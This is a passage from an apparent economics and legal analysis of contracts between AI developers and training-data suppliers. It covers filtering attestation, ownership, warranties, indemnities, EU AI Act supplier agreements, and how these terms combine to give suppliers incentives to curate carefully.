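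Unlike data attribution, a signed record can give the supplier credit for removing documents. The developer can pay a flat fee for the filtering whether or not it adds to revenue. However, the supplier could pad the input with hazardous text so that the filter removes more, or add unfiltered files afterwards. The developer should therefore pay for running the filter, not for each document removed, and accept only files that match the signed output. The filter may also be poor, as Anthropic found with the classifier that scored best on test documents.

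Process terms bring the supplier's preventive work closer to being verifiable, which is the first option Baiman, Fischer and Rajan identify. The terms do this well for steps done by software, but much less well for steps that depend on human judgement.

### Ownership

The developer could also bring curation in-house. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters because no contract covers every situation. The owner of an asset decides how to use it whenever the contract doesn't specify. This strengthens the owner's bargaining position, which gives the owner more reason to invest in the asset and the other party less reason to.

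Suppose that in the two-firm example, where revenue is *x* + 2*y*, the firms can't agree on payment until the work is done, and then split the gain from a deal equally. If the supplier owns the data, it can get 60% of the value of its curation by selling to a rival, and the developer can get 60% of the value of its own work by using other data. The supplier then receives 0.6*x* plus half of the remaining 0.4*x*, or 0.8*x*, plus an amount that depends only on *y*. It chooses *x* = 0.8, which is much closer to the efficient level of 1 than the 0.2 it chooses with a 20% revenue share.

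If the developer owns the data, it can get 60% of the total revenue without the supplier, and the supplier has nothing to sell elsewhere. The supplier's payment falls to 0.2*x* plus an amount that depends on *y*, so the supplier chooses *x* = 0.2. The developer chooses *y* = 1.6 whoever owns the data. Joint surplus is 2.4 if the supplier owns the data and 2.1 if the developer does.

Developer ownership becomes better than supplier ownership if the developer's work is worthless without this supplier's data. A supplier that owned the data could then claim half the value the developer's work added, so the developer would cut its effort to 1 and joint surplus would fall to 1.98.

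Grossman and Hart's argument gives a reason to let labelling firms keep some rights to their data when buyers can see quality as they bargain but can't prove it in court. The argument fails when a firm's effort stays hidden, because a rival buyer won't pay more for a second check of the data if it can't tell whether the check happened.

Bringing the work in-house also helps with hidden effort, because a manager can watch reviewers work, see the original logs and change the procedure the same day without proving anything to a court. The reviewers also don't keep the $200,000 saved by skipping a second check. But they can still be careless, and their managers may want to skip the check to save the money. A developer that hires its own lawyers may also lose a specialist firm's experience and have to pay them when it has no work for them. Bringing the work in-house also doesn't address harm to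 outsiders that the developer doesn't have to pay for.

### Warranties and indemnities

A *warranty* is a supplier's promise that the data have certain qualities. UNCITRAL's draft provisions would imply several such promises unless the parties agreed otherwise. The data would have to be as good as the buyer could reasonably expect, match any sample, and suit any particular purpose the buyer had made known, unless the buyer wasn't relying on the supplier's judgement. A court would assess this by considering the data's authenticity, completeness and accuracy, among other things.

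This could help a developer whose contract says little about quality. If the developer told a labelling firm that it wanted to train a medical chatbot, the firm could be in breach for delivering answers too careless for that purpose. But the developer would still have to prove the carelessness, and the draft leaves damages and most other remedies to national law.

Publishers might not be bound by these promises. The draft exempts "passive" suppliers, such as a supplier that merely lets the buyer collect data and has no control over the data's quality. UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (2026) summarises a June meeting where participants discussed a news publisher letting a software company use its articles to develop an AI model. One suggestion was that the rules might not cover this arrangement because the publisher isn't "providing" data. A developer that wants a publisher to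 correct or document its archive should therefore say so in the contract.

Under the EU's Data Act, as Montinaro explains, a business can't unilaterally impose a data contract term that excludes its liability for gross negligence or makes it the sole judge of whether the data conform to the contract. If a developer imposes an acceptance test that it alone judges, the clause may be unenforceable, which is another reason to appoint a neutral tester.

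An *indemnity* is a promise to reimburse specified losses, such as the cost of a copyright claim over the data. A court has to verify the claim, its cost and its link to the data. Verifying these is easier than judging curation when a photographer sues over an identifiable picture, but much harder when a chatbot trained on thousands of sources gives dangerous advice.

An indemnity can make a supplier paid from gross revenue bear part of any damages. A supplier that receives 20% of gross revenue and indemnifies the developer for 20% of damages is in the same position as one that receives 20% of revenue net of damages, so it has the same reason to filter its data. As under net sharing, the supplier's limited funds restrict how much it can pay, unless it buys insurance.

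Montinaro points out that contractual liability also extends only to the parties to the contract. If a labelling firm buys answers from a subcontractor, the developer generally can't use its contract with the firm to sue the subcontractor, but it can require the firm to impose the same terms on its suppliers. Montinaro suggests that a data pool, in which all contributors sign one agreement and can monitor each other, may work better than a long chain of contracts.

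### The AI Act's supplier agreements

The EU's AI Act makes some of these agreements compulsory. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, and any firm that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms.

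The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices (the National Law Review reported the amendment's entry into force in July 2026).

It is unclear how far the rule covers data. Montinaro notes that the European Parliament's 2023 draft expressly mentioned suppliers of data, but Article 25 doesn't. A labelling firm plausibly supplies a service, but it is less clear whether a publisher's archive is a component. General-purpose chatbots are also not automatically high-risk, so much of the trade in training data may fall outside the rule.

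Where it does apply, the rule could make process evidence easier to obtain, because a provider can insist on the records it needs to comply. A court or regulator can check that the agreement exists and that the supplier handed over what it promised. The rule doesn't require a particular form of payment, so the parties could use a flat fee or a revenue share.

### Combining the terms

| Term | What a court has to verify | Main weakness for training data |
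|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Revenue | Small suppliers have little at stake |
| Deferred payment | That an agreed fault emerged in time | Customers may suffer first |
| Inspection with penalties | Faults that the developer and customers find | The developer may invent faults |
| Sharing failure costs | The failure, its cost and usually its cause | The cause is often unclear |
| Repeated dealing | Nothing | Needs likely detection and steady demand |
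| Audits and records | That certain steps took place | Staff may do the steps badly |
| Developer ownership | Who owns the data and tools | Weakens an outside supplier's incentive |
| Warranty | The quality of the delivered data | Poor quality is hard to prove |
| Indemnity | The loss and its link to the data | The supplier may be unable to pay |
| AI Act agreement | That the agreement exists and the supplier kept it | Covers only high-risk systems |

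Several terms can be enough together when each is too weak alone. Suppose the second lawyer's checks would add $3 million to the model's revenue, and the supplier has a 1% share, so it gains $30,000 by doing them. The developer also holds back $150,000 for a year, and the supplier's future orders are worth $300,000. If skipping the checks has a 39% chance of being discovered and costing the supplier both sums, its expected losses are about $59,000 and $118,000. Including the $30,000 share, the supplier would give up about $207,000 by skipping the checks, slightly more than the $200,000 it would save. Without the revenue share, it would give up only about $177,000, so it would skip them.

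But the developer could close that gap more cheaply by holding back another $60,000. At the borrowing costs above, that would waste about $6,000, and auditing the developer's revenue could easily cost more. The revenue share is the better addition if the supplier can't afford to wait for more of its payment, or if the developer could tell that the checks were missing but couldn't prove it.

Neither addition helps much with filtering hazardous text, because that filtering may add nothing to revenue. The developer would do better to pay a flat fee for an attested filter.
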